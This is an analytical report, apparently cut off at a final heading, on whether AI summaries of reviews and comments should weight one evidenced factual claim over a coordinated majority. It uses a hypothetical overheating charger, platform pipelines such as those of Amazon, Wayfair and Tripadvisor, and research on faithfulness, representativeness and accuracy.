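# Should summarization models weight one evidenced claim over a coordinated majority?

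## How AI summaries of reviews and comments are made

An AI review summary is a short text, usually one paragraph, that a language model writes from many customer reviews, comments or forum posts. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. On the big platforms, the model is the last step in a pipeline, a chain of programs that collects the texts, sorts them and selects which ones to pass to the model. In this report, a *summarizer* is a language model, or a pipeline containing one, that turns many reviews, comments or posts into a short text.

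Amazon began showing AI summaries of reviews in the United States on 14 August 2023. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) lists Walmart, Best Buy, Yelp, Apple's App Store and Google Play among the other platforms that have them, and notes that the summary typically appears above all the reviews. Travel sites have followed, including Tripadvisor, Booking.com, Google Maps and the tour seller GetYourGuide, according to the travel industry news site PhocusWire. Governments have started to summarize replies to public consultations in much the same way, and search engines compose answers from forum threads. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) cites a Morning Consult survey in which 58% of American adults said they refer to AI-generated summaries when they search online, though that figure covers search summaries of every kind.

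### The pipeline

A typical system has four steps: collect recent texts, extract the common themes, score the sentiment on each theme, and generate a paragraph.

Companies first choose which reviews their summaries can use. Tripadvisor draws on the past 12 months, and Booking.com writes summaries for properties with at least 15 text reviews from the past three years, the companies told PhocusWire. Amazon uses only reviews from verified purchases. Apple first removes reviews that contain spam, profanity or fraud.

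The next step is to identify themes. Apple's system, which arrived with iOS 18.4, uses a language model to break each review into "insights", each a single statement about one topic with one sentiment. Another model names the topic of each insight, and the system then merges names that mean the same thing. Amazon uses a cheaper method, in large part because its system has to process more than 200 million reviews and ratings a year. *Going beyond AI assistants* (2025), a post by Amazon's engineers that HKU SPACE reprints, describes using older machine-learning methods for keyword extraction and sentiment scoring, and a small language model only for the prose.

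Amazon shows shoppers the sentiment scores as a green check mark beside a feature that reviewers like, an orange minus sign beside one they dislike, and a gray mark beside a neutral one. Shoppers can also tap a feature to see the number of positive and negative mentions and some representative reviews, as Amazon (2023) announced for its Indian shop.

The system then has to choose what to include, because the summary is only a short paragraph. Apple selects topics by "prioritizing topic popularity", while also considering balance, relevance, helpfulness and freshness, and it picks insights that agree with the app's overall rating. A third model summarizes these in 100 to 300 characters. Apple trained that model first on summaries written by human experts, then on pairs of the model's own drafts and human editors' corrections. Amazon says its paragraph covers the features and sentiment "frequently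 mentioned across written reviews".

All of this amounts to *frequency weighting*, which means giving a point more prominence when more contributions make it. A contribution is one review, comment or post. Even attempts at balance depend on frequency. GetYourGuide always includes the most common constructive criticism, and Google Maps shows no summary where it can't find a consistent theme.

Frequency weighting is a sensible default. Someone buying a chair wants to know whether most people find it comfortable, and they can learn that from a count. Rare remarks are also often useless, such as a complaint about the courier, a review of the wrong product, or a complaint from a buyer who didn't read the manual. Frequency weighting becomes a problem when a point is both rare and important.

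### The charger

Suppose a phone charger has 200 reviews. Of these, 120 appeared in the same week and praise it in nearly identical words. Another 79 come from buyers with no connection to one another or to the seller. They write about charging speed, price and a rather short cable, and none mentions overheating. The last reviewer reports that the plug became dangerously hot, and attaches dated photographs and a thermometer reading.

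That last review contains a *lone evidenced claim*, meaning a factual claim that one contributor (or very few) makes with support such as a photograph, a measurement, a document or a checkable detail. The 120 look like a *coordinated majority*, meaning a large share of contributions that agree because someone organised, copied or paid for them, rather than because their authors reached the same view independently. The example leaves open whether the charger has a fault, because the summarizer has only the 200 reviews to go on.

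*End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact public description of a review summarization pipeline, including its steps and thresholds. It describes the pipeline at Wayfair, a furniture retailer, but we can apply the same steps to the example of the hot charger plug.

A language model first extracts up to five "aspects" from each review separately and labels each one positive, mixed or negative. This step might record the report as "plug temperature, negative", without its evidence. A thermometer reading and a passing complaint that the plug gets warm would produce the same record. Apple's insights keep more of the wording, but they are also standardized single-topic statements, and Apple doesn't mention including the evidence for a statement in them. Neither published account describes any use of photographs.

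Wayfair's engineers then counted how often each aspect occurred in a first batch of data, left those above 30 occurrences (the 95th percentile) unchanged, and had a model merge the rarer ones into broader terms. This cut the number of distinct aspects in the dataset they released from 178,054 to 19,014. A complaint about "plug temperature" could end up under "quality", among many positive comments, or under "safety", where it would be the only comment.

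An aspect mentioned in only one review is dropped at the next step, because the pipeline keeps only the five most frequently mentioned aspects of each product. It then gathers up to 200 reviews that mention those five. If there are more, it samples them at random in proportion to how common each pairing of aspect and sentiment is. The full review texts, including thermometer readings, are used again at this step, but only for the reviews selected this way. The charger has so few reviews that sampling hardly matters. For a product with 2,000 reviews, even a uniform draw would give each review a one in ten chance of reaching the model, and a draw that favours common pairings probably gives a rare complaint a smaller chance.

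The remaining material has to fit into 300 to 500 characters. Juanjo Rodriguez, chief AI officer of the hotel-data company Lighthouse, told PhocusWire, "It's impossible to be nuanced. You don't have the space." He also pointed out that the models pick out what reviews have in common, which is nearly the opposite of what a guest choosing between hotels needs.

Wayfair's quality checks would not catch the loss. Human evaluators compared 341 summaries with the original reviews, found no errors in 285, and recorded only 27 omissions. But those products had about 150 reviews each on average, and no 500-character text can mention everything that 150 people bring up, so the evaluators must have been counting omissions of prominent aspects. Boytsov and colleagues also ran a three-week live test on 493,208 products, in which the summaries raised the rate at which visitors put items in their carts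 by 0.3%. That increase is a good reason for a shop to want summaries, but it doesn't measure whether a true warning gets through.

Amazon does not publish its thresholds, so outsiders have had to infer them. In Zhai and Ching's reconstruction, reviews that mention none of the extracted keywords do not affect the summary. In their preliminary draft of April 2026, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, they found that Amazon displayed at most eight keywords per product. The rarest displayed keyword appeared, on average, in 2.3% of reviews for products that Amazon itself sells and in 3.4% for other products. The report of the hot plug is one review in 200, or 0.5%, which is below both averages.

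Better fraud detection probably wouldn't fix this. Deleting all 120 suspicious reviews would make the hot plug report one in 80, or 1.25%, still well under those averages. The coordinated praise makes things worse (and Zhai and Ching argue that summaries give such reviews extra weight), but a pipeline that goes by counts would most likely leave out the hot plug report even if all the reviews were honest.

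Averages hide a good deal of variation, and rare complaints do sometimes appear in summaries. Seller_pvItnYoyxDOsZ, in *Appearance of Feature Ratings on a Listing with 8 Reviews*, asked on Amazon's seller forum whether it was normal for the feature to appear so early, and Amazon staff replied that there is no minimum number of reviews. With eight reviews, a single buyer provides an eighth of the evidence. Seller_fvJ1D7zFUvfBV, in *AI reviews are misleading and damaging our brand*, raised the opposite concern from the charger example. The seller reported that a few low-star reviews had come to dominate the summary of a product rated 4.6, that the summary quoted an old, harsh review word for word, and that sales had suffered. This account comes from an interested party and involves a few reviews rather than one, but it suggests that highlighting a rare complaint can hurt a seller when the complaint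 is wrong or out of date.

### Giving everything to one model

The obvious alternative is to skip the counting and give all the texts to a single language model. This is easy in the charger example. The reviews in Wayfair's dataset average 124 characters, so 200 of that length total about 25,000 characters, a small input for any current model. With no theme threshold or sampling, the model receives the thermometer reading in the reviewer's own words.

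The model now makes the selection, which depends on its instructions and training. There is no set cut-off of 30 occurrences or five aspects to look up. A model asked only to summarize what customers think may well produce the same paragraph as the pipeline, since that phrase sounds like a request for the common view.

Long inputs add another difficulty. For *OpinioRAG*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2025) collected about 1,500 reviews per hotel, roughly 207,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and compared two ways of summarizing them. In the first, a model received the reviews directly, along with a list of topics to cover. In the second, a search program pulled out the ten most relevant sentences for each topic, and the model wrote from those. Summaries were scored from 0 to 100 by their overlap in single words with an expert's list of pros and cons. GPT-4o-mini scored 30.0 on the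 pros and 19.0 on the cons when it worked from the reviews directly, and 35.9 and 30.6 with the search step. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern. These models and their scores are long out of date. The gap between pros and cons, which appeared under both methods, is more likely to persist. Nayeem and Rafiei connect it to the scarcity of negative reviews, which makes drawbacks harder to find.

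The search step also matters for the charger because a search for "overheating" finds the relevant sentence whether one reviewer wrote it or fifty did. At this stage, the report is found only if someone thought to put overheating on the list of topics. Someone probably would for chargers, but the search doesn't help with a fault that nobody expected.

### Three possible summaries

Whatever the machinery, something comes out at the end. For the charger there are three serious candidates. The first leaves the report out:

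> Customers praise this charger for its fast charging, compact size and solid build. Many consider it good value. Some find the cable a little short.

The second mentions it as a single documented report:

> Customers praise this charger for its speed, compact size and solid build. Some find the cable a little short. One reviewer reports that the plug became dangerously hot and posted dated photographs and a thermometer reading. No other review mentions overheating.

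The third leads with it as a fact:

> This charger's plug overheats to dangerous temperatures, as dated photographs and a thermometer reading show. Customers otherwise praise its fast charging, compact size and solid build, though some find the cable a little short.

Frequency weighting produces the summary that omits the report. It includes the short cable, which several buyers mentioned, and leaves out the hot plug because only one did. The two sentences describing the report would also take up about 150 characters, half of the longest summary Apple allows, which is a lot for 0.5% of the reviews.

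The rival rule is *evidence weighting*, which gives a factual point prominence according to how strongly the contributions, taken together, support it. The rule applies only to points that evidence can settle, such as whether the plug overheats. Whether the charger looks nice is a matter of taste, and for that readers want a count of opinions. Evidence weighting considers all the contributions, so a reviewer with a photograph is not automatically believed. The 79 buyers who mention no heat are also part of the evidence. Their silence suggests that the fault, if it exists, does not affect every unit, although a buyer whose charger runs a little hot might not notice or bother to write about it.

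So evidence weighting counts against the summary that omits the report, but it is not enough to decide between the other two. The thermometer reading might be strong enough to justify saying outright that the charger overheats. Or it might justify saying only that one buyer documented a hot plug, which is true even if the cause was a bad wall socket. A summarizer that has only the 200 reviews must still choose one of the three summaries.

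## Three standards for a summary: faithful, representative, accurate

To choose between the three charger summaries, we need a standard for a good summary, and researchers use at least three. A summary is *faithful* if the source texts support everything in it. It is *representative* to the degree that it reflects the range of views in those texts and how common each one is. It is *accurate* if what a reader concludes about the world from it is true. For most products, a summary that does well on one standard will do tolerably on the others, but for the charger the standards conflict.

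### Faithfulness

Evaluators usually check faithfulness one sentence at a time. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a paper on how people judge faithfulness, includes a typical rule that every factual claim in a sentence must be "directly supported by, or trivially entailed by" the source document. A sentence fails if it adds information, contradicts the source or contains an unsupported inference.

Programs can apply such a rule at scale. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by three language models. A smaller model estimated the probability that the trial record entails each sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the record is. The faithfulness score is the fraction of sentences for which this probability exceeds 0.5, so a ten-sentence summary with one invented sentence scores 0.9.

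Researchers developed these checks because earlier models produced summaries with invented content. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes a large study by Maynez and colleagues, who found such content in over 30% of generated summaries. The standard score at the time, which counts words shared with a reference summary, did not reveal it.

Most of these checks assume a single source document, but 200 reviews can disagree. Suppose the 120 near-identical reviews all call the charger "very safe" and one other review says the plug overheats. Under a strict reading of the rule, "the charger is safe" and "the plug overheats" both fail because each contradicts part of the source, while under a loose reading both pass because each has support somewhere. Sentences that name whose view they report, such as "one reviewer measured a dangerously hot plug", pass under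 either reading.

Omission is a bigger gap. The summary that leaves out the hot plug gets a perfect score because the reviews support everything in it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes detecting omissions by replacing a fact in the source with a plausible alternative, then measuring whether a language model assigns the same summary a lower probability. If we changed "dangerously hot" to "slightly warm" in the charger review, the probability should fall for a summary that mentions the heat and hardly change for one that omits it. The signal depends partly on wording, though, and it weakened substantially when the researchers rephrased the source without changing its meaning. The method also requires someone to choose which fact to test.

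Models don't always meet even this narrow standard. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26.42% of cases. They tested six models on 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast news interviews. Each summary condensed a single text, so the models did not have to weigh one reviewer against another. GPT-4o-mini labelled every original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and they counted a pair with different labels as a change of framing.

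The 26% is an average over reviews and interviews. The rates for individual models appear in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), and in Alessa and colleagues' replies to their peer reviewers. They average about 22% for product reviews and 30% for interviews. On reviews, the rates ranged from 14.5% for Llama-3-8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini. All six models are now small or old. Size alone didn't help much within the test, since Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the open models, changed the label of 26.5% of reviews.

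I expect the true rate of unfaithful tone to be lower than 22%. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' own star ratings in 92% of 500 test cases. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, up to 15% of pairs could get different labels without any change in tone. The errors are surely not independent, because a summary repeats much of its review, but labelling noise could still explain a good part of the lower rates.

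Some of the changed labels also look harmless. In the paper's example, a buyer praises a Samsung tablet at length, then lists its faults and returns it, disappointed. The review was labeled "neutral" and GPT-3.5's summary "negative". But the summary mentions what the buyer liked, what went wrong and the return, which seems fair. A peer reviewer similarly objected that a shift of emphasis can be reasonable editorial judgment, and added that the study had no human summarizers for comparison. Alessa and colleagues answered that a summary of a review should keep the writer's judgment, and that platforms use models at a scale where human summarizers aren't an option.

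The changes were not mainly in one direction either. In the published breakdown for four of the models, GPT-3.5 made 7.9% of review summaries more positive and 8.1% more negative, and Phi-3-mini made more than twice as many negative changes as positive ones. The most common change in all four was from positive to neutral. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* nevertheless described the models as leaning positive.

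### Representativeness

A summary can pass every sentence-level check and still misrepresent the reviews as a whole. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. A summary that draws only on the satisfied guests is faithful, but it leaves out the noise complaints.

One way to measure the distortion is to compare shares. Let $p_i$ be the share of view $i$ in the sources and $q_i$ its share in the summary, counted for instance in words. The gap between them is

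$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The factor of one half prevents double counting, since every misplaced word adds to one view's share and takes from another's. $D$ is 0 when the shares match and 1 when the summary and the sources have no view in common. For the hotel, a summary with only praise has a gap of ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a paper on political bias in news summaries, calls matching shares "ratio fairness". In its example of an unfair summary, left, centre and right sources make up 50%, 25% and 25% of the input but 80%, 15% and 5% of the output, which is a gap of 0.3.

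This formula treats all views as equally different. Thakur and colleagues at Amazon prefer a distance measure that accounts for the order of opinions. On their seven-step scale, replacing the strongest praise with the strongest complaint counts as an error six times as large as confusing two neighbouring steps. Some systems, such as *REFER* (2025), use a model to check drafts against counts of opinions.

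The alternative is to check whether each view appears at all. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) instructs evaluators to list the distinct positive and negative opinions in the reviews and work out what proportion of each group the summary mentions. For the charger, the summary that omits the hot plug covers all four positive points (speed, size, build and value) but only one of two negative points, so it leans positive. This method ignores how many people hold each opinion, so the hot plug counts as much as the short cable.

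Coverage can also be measured for each contributor. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) borrows a method from voting theory, treating contributors as voters and the statements in a summary as the committee they elect. In a test on a ten-statement summary, the method identified contributors who wanted better traffic flow as under-represented. A more direct approach is to ask people how well a summary represents their own view, as was done for the DeliberationBank dataset.

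Matching each view's share of the charger reviews leads to a very different summary from covering every view. In a 100-word summary, strict proportionality would leave half a word for the report of the hot plug. If general praise, the remarks on speed, price and cable, and the heat report each got equal space, the heat report would get 33 words.

We can also apply the formula to the three summaries from the previous section, with overheating as one view and everything else as the other. The summary that omits the report has a nearly perfect gap of 0.005. The summary that states the overheating as a fact uses 15 of its 34 words on it, for a gap of 0.44. The summary that attributes the report to one reviewer, and adds that no other review mentions overheating, uses 22 of 41 words, for a gap of 0.53. The most careful summary gets the worst score because the attribution and context add words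 about overheating. I think this counts against using word share as the measure here. A summary can also convey a share by stating it, and readers can learn exactly how common the complaint is from "one of 200 reviewers", however long the rest of the sentence is.

Another difficulty is that $p_i$ describes only the texts. Thakur and colleagues state that their target shares are an input to the system, not a claim about the underlying population. The shares leave out buyers who never write a review and count a seller who posts 120 reviews 120 times. A summary can therefore match the shares in the reviews exactly and still misrepresent what customers think.

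Quan and Shen tested whether deployed summaries match the tone of the reviews behind them. They collected the AI summaries of 905 TripAdvisor hotels in 21 American cities, along with 96,630 reviews from the preceding year, and scored both with VADER, a program that rates the sentiment of a text from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, a difference of 0.23. The difference was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, and reached about 0.45 for low-quality hotels. Quan and Shen suggest that language models have a built-in tendency towards positive wording, and that they rely on it when the reviews contain little information.

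Holtz (2026) discussed Quan and Shen's work at a Federal Trade Commission conference in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*. He called their result striking but asked how well it would hold up under other ways of measuring sentiment. He also thought one dataset and one summarizer were too little to support a claim about AI systems in general. Quan and Shen themselves list the single platform and the use of VADER among their limitations.

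How sentiment is measured matters a lot here. VADER adds up ratings of individual words to a total $s$ and converts it to roughly $s/\sqrt{s^2+15}$, so a text with several positive words scores close to 1. For example, a hotel might have seven reviews, six with four words of praise each, rated +2 apiece, and one with a single word of complaint, rated −2. The six score 0.90 each and the seventh scores −0.46, for an average of 0.71. A summary with six of these words of praise and one of complaint, matching the ratio of positive to negative reviews, scores 0.93. The gap between the summary's score and the reviews' average is nearly as large as the reported difference, even though the summary doesn't favour praise.

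With four complaints in every ten reviews, the same arithmetic gives a larger difference, 0.36, so the pattern across ratings doesn't establish whether the bias is real either. The arithmetic doesn't explain why hotels with fewer reviews show a larger difference, and that part of the result may well be a real bias. A better test would have people count the complaints in the summaries and in the reviews.

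### Accuracy

To measure accuracy, an evaluator would ask readers what they believe after reading a summary and compare their answers with the facts. This is expensive, and for the charger, someone would also have to test the plug.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, built an approximate test for whether a news preview, the headline and picture that people see on social media, is misleading. A language model writes down what it infers about the event from the preview alone, then does the same with the full article. If the two interpretations differ substantially on what happened or what it implies, the preview counts as misleading, even when every word of it is correct. Li and colleagues kept 6,000 previews on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict, and human annotators agreed with the verdicts more than 94% of the time. Other models were then given the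 previews and full articles and asked to identify the misleading previews. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 42% of them, and a 235-billion-parameter version caught 76%.

The same test would work for reviews, with all 200 texts in place of the article. A reader of all 200 would know about the hot plug, unlike a reader of a summary that omits it. But Li and colleagues could treat the article as the truth, and nobody can do that with a set of reviews. The 120 may be paid, and the lone reviewer may have had a bad wall socket, so even someone who read all the reviews could end up with a false belief about the charger.

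Copying sentences word for word doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) gives the example of a summary made of copied sentences about a steak-eating contest. Two annotators marked it misleading because it could make readers think the football players and wrestlers had won.

The summary sentence "Reviews praise its safety" raises the same problem for the charger. If the 120 near-identical reviews call the charger very safe, the sentence is faithful. It is also representative, since it reports a claim made in 60% of the reviews. But a reader will probably conclude that the charger is safe, and if the plug overheats, that conclusion is false and possibly dangerous.

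Evaluation methods sometimes mix up these standards. *LFOSum* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2024), which preceded the same authors' *OpinioRAG*, proposed a score called "sentiment factuality". For each feature of a hotel, the score checks whether the summary has the same sentiment as the majority of the retrieved review sentences, and treats a match as factually correct. This does little harm for matters of taste, but for the charger's safety it would mark a warning as an error because most reviewers had written something else. GPT-4o-mini scored 92 out of 100 on one version of this test, which is evidence that it follows the majority, but the test doesn't measure whether the majority was right.

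For the three charger summaries, accuracy depends on a fact that the summarizer doesn't have:

| What the summary does with the report | Share gap | What a reader probably concludes | If this charger model has a fault | If a bad wall socket caused the heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0.005 | There is no known heat problem | Wrong | Right |
| Attributes it to one reviewer | 0.53 | One buyer had a hot plug, and there may be a fault | Right, but unsure | Right, but wary |
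| States it as a fact | 0.44 | The charger is dangerous | Right | Wrong |

### Reporting people and reporting the world

A count of the reviews can confirm that "most reviewers say it is safe", but only a test of the charger can confirm that "it is safe". If a summary's attributed sentences are faithful, they are true as reports of what the reviews contain, even if the summarizer has no information about plugs. Attribution also removes the apparent contradiction in the sources, because "most reviewers call it safe" and "one reviewer measured a dangerously hot plug" can both be true. It adds very few words, and shops' review summaries often use it already ("customers praise...").

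This is a real gain, and it explains why the attributed summary holds up in the last two columns of the table. But the standards still conflict, partly because of how readers use reports. People read charger reviews to learn about the charger, so they take "reviewers praise its safety" as evidence that it is safe. They would also reasonably assume that the summary would mention any serious warning in the reviews.

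Alessa and colleagues tested how much the tone of a reported opinion affects people who are deciding what to buy. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they recruited 70 people, who read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. In every summary, a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that participants said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after a summary and 52.3% of the time after an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after a summary. The reported chi-squared of 78 implies nearly 700 answers, or about ten per person. The test treats those answers as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is, but a difference of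 31 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment shows what happens when a summary reverses a reviewer's verdict, not the effect of a typical AI summary. In the four models with a published breakdown, only about 4% of review summaries went from neutral or negative to positive. The paper's abstract doesn't mention the reversal and reports that people are "32% more likely" to buy after reading a model's summary. (The figure is a difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 60%.) Someone who reads only the abstract will probably conclude that AI summaries in general raise sales by a third. The abstract is a short, attributed report of a real experiment, but leaving out one condition makes it misleading.

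Accurate attribution also requires information about where the reviews came from, which the text of a single review rarely provides. "Most reviews call it safe" is true, since 120 of the 200 do. But if one person working for the seller wrote all 120, "most reviewers call it safe" is false, because 79 of the other 80 reviewers don't mention heat and one reports it.

Attribution also doesn't settle what to include. "Most reviewers call it safe" takes 27 characters, and "One reviewer posted photos and a thermometer reading of a dangerously hot plug" takes 78. With full stops and a space, the pair comes to just over 100 characters, which is too long for the shortest summaries that Apple's system writes, and it leaves out speed, price and the cable. Some true sentences have to be cut, and faithfulness can't determine which, since all of them are faithful. Matching each view's share of the reviews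 favours whatever most reviews mention, and covering every view takes more space than there is.

Accuracy gives some guidance, because the sentence most worth including is the one that would do most to correct a reader's harmful false belief. But to apply that rule, the summarizer has to estimate how likely the report is to be true and how much harm omitting it would cause, and the phrase "one reviewer reports" doesn't establish either.

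## Minority opinions and rare reports of serious harm

"Minority view" can mean an opinion few people hold, such as that a charger is ugly, or a factual report few people make, such as that its plug overheats. Research on summarization often treats the two together. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) tests ways of choosing a small, varied sample of reviews for a model to summarize. It suggests as future work that analysts might prioritize "safety-related issues, minority viewpoints, or emerging concerns". All are likely to be rare in the source texts, so a system that counts mentions will tend to drop them, but there are different reasons for keeping each.

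Fairness is a reason to include rare opinions in a summary. If a council asks residents about a new bypass and 5% oppose it, the council should hear their view, even if it ends up disagreeing, because they took part on the same terms as everyone else. How much space their view should get is open to dispute. Thakur and colleagues wrote several fairness tests for a model acting as judge, and in one of them the answer that covers more distinct viewpoints wins, even if it gives rare opinions far more room than their share.

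A rare factual report deserves space in a summary only if it is true and matters to readers. If a plug overheats, buyers need the warning even if only one reviewer in 200 noticed.

One quick way to tell an opinion from a report of harm is to ask whether its author could be mistaken. If the plug had not been hot, the report of it would lose its place in the summary, but the complaint about the charger's looks would keep whatever place it had because it makes no factual claim.

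### Minority opinions in public debates

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how well summaries represent people with unusual opinions. The researchers collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugee policy. Five language models wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one question, read a summary, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their perspective. They also rated how informative and neutral it was and whether policymakers should use it, and compared it with a second summary. The researchers call the full dataset DeliberationBank.

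Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many studies have a language model do the rating. Here, general-purpose models given the same summaries and written opinions matched people's ratings poorly, with correlations below 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement). The researchers therefore trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgments. On the remaining 900, its average correlation with people was about 0.48, against about 0.20 for the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the shortfall may be noise in the human ratings. Only one person judged each item, so we can't know how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed. The general-purpose judges are also old now, but anyone who uses a newer model to certify that summaries are fair should first check it against people in the same way.

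The researchers then used DeliberationJudge to score 18 summarizers, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. To study minorities they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways:

- **By self-report.** Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Those who answered yes counted as the minority.
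- **By content.** A program turned each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings had similar numbers. It then measured how isolated each opinion was compared with its 20 nearest neighbours. The most isolated tenth counted as the minority. The program did this separately for supporters, opponents and undecided people on tariffs, and within eight topics on AI, so it picked out unusual reasoning as well as unusual conclusions.

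Every model's summaries represented the self-reported minority less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the minority defined by content, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The researchers repeated the content test on all ten questions, with 300 opinions each, and found an average gap of 0.036, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models. When they picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was 0.001.

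One point on the original five-point rating scale corresponds to 0.125 on DeliberationJudge's scale, so a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point and a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6. That is small for any one person but very consistent, and it is half the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

It is less clear that the summaries were unfair. Even a summary that gave every opinion exactly its share of words would say little about a rare one, and the person who held it would presumably feel less well represented. The random groups rule out group size as the explanation, but they don't show whether rare opinions received less than their share. DeliberationJudge may also give low scores to unusual text, since it was trained on a limited set of human ratings and its scores agree with them only moderately.

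The people who called themselves a minority and the people whose opinions were outliers by content hardly overlap, which the researchers find striking. People in both groups made up 9.0% of those in either group on tariffs and 9.6% on AI. But small groups rarely overlap much. The published figures imply that about 110 of the 1,000 people in the tariff survey called themselves a minority, 108 were outliers by content, and about 18 were both. If the two were unrelated, about 12 people would be in both groups. So people with unusual opinions seem slightly more likely than others to call themselves a minority, though most don't.

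Rarity alone also seems a poor guide to what deserves space. One self-described minority respondent wrote only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, which is a common position. One of the content outliers uses AI to help ferment kombucha. Fairness might justify a brief mention of either, but a policymaker would lose little if the summary left out the kombucha. Run on the charger reviews, the same program would probably pick out both the thermometer reading and any unusual use for the cable, but it would not identify which one a shopper needs to know about. Methods that aim to represent each opinion fairly would not either, whether they merge beliefs before writing, as in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), or prompt a model to consider frequencies, as in *REFER*.

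Models may also neglect personal experience, which is where rare reports of harm come from. *DOCKET* (2026) compares model-written feedback on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. Sixty percent of the models' claims were about procedure, against 16% of people's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience. The models were writing comments, so the result may not apply to summarizing, where a model has other people's experiences to draw on. Still, *DOCKET* argues that a summarizing tool with the same tendency would give an agency the view of "the median lawyer", which the agency already knows.

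### The Tripadvisor summaries

The best-documented case of summaries omitting factual reports involves hotels. For the July/August 2026 issue of *Which? Travel*, the British consumer group's magazine, Kate Pasola compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries with the reviews beneath them. In the summary for the Riu Palace Santa Maria, a five-star resort in Cape Verde, the cleanliness was "spotless" and the restaurants "earn rave reviews".

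When Which? checked in March, the hotel's reviews contained 102 mentions of food poisoning. Guests posted 32 one- and two-star reviews between December 2025 and April 2026, and 14 described serious illness in the reviewer's party. One guest wrote that she was given raw chicken, and another posted photographs of flies and birds in the buffet. At least 412 people who say they fell ill after staying there have joined a group legal action, and there have been reports of seven deaths since 2023. The hotel's owner, RIU, told Which? that its hotels in Cape Verde follow the strictest international hygiene standards and that outside consultants certify them.

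Many of these reviews mix opinion with fact. Guests described the food as "awful, bland, unsafe and inedible". Blandness is a matter of taste, but safety depends on conditions in the kitchen, so the food could have been unsafe however many guests enjoyed their dinner.

"Spotless" is also worse than an omission, because it reassures readers about hygiene, which a summary that left the subject out would not do. The summary also states the praise as fact instead of attributing it to some of the guests.

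Several guests at the Kaia Coracesium in Turkey wrote that male staff repeatedly harassed them sexually, and two reported that a staff member had followed their daughters to ask for their social media details. The summary called the service "friendly", and its closest reference to the allegations was "lapses in service noted by a few". A pipeline like Wayfair's could easily blur such complaints, because it would label both a waiter's harassment and a waiter's slow service "service, negative".

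Tripadvisor told Which? that its system identifies the most common themes, a form of frequency weighting, and treats reviews equally whatever their rating. It explained that serious but relatively rare issues may therefore not become a "dominant theme", while a busy pool or a great location tends to appear prominently. But the company rejects the premise of the investigation. It says its summaries are not meant to replace individual reviews, and that travellers can click through to the quotes behind each point.

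A short summary can carry such a warning. Google's overview of the Riu Palace mentioned "potential for illness" and birds in the buffet areas, according to the Which? press release. The comparison is imperfect because Google appears to draw on more than guest reviews. Its overview of another hotel mentioned the chain's poor standing in national ratings.

Tripadvisor also has a rule based on severity instead of frequency. Its systems automatically suppress a listing's AI summary when travellers warn of serious safety incidents "such as death, drugging or sexual assault". This lets Tripadvisor stop praising a hotel without first deciding whether the warning is true. But the Riu Palace and the Kaia Coracesium both had summaries when Which? looked, so food poisoning and harassment apparently fell outside the rule, or the system missed them. A missing summary is also a weak warning, because travellers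 may not guess why it is missing and still have to find the relevant reviews. And if a single warning is enough, a competitor could remove a hotel's summary by inventing a warning.

More than one reviewer made these reports. At the Riu Palace, 14 of 32 low-rated reviews mentioned illness, so it was probably one of the most common complaints among them. GetYourGuide's rule of always including the most common criticism might well have put it in the summary. For the charger, the same rule would pick the short cable. A platform could fix much of what Which? found by counting complaints more carefully, but that wouldn't help when only one person reports a problem.

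### How often rare reports turn out to be right

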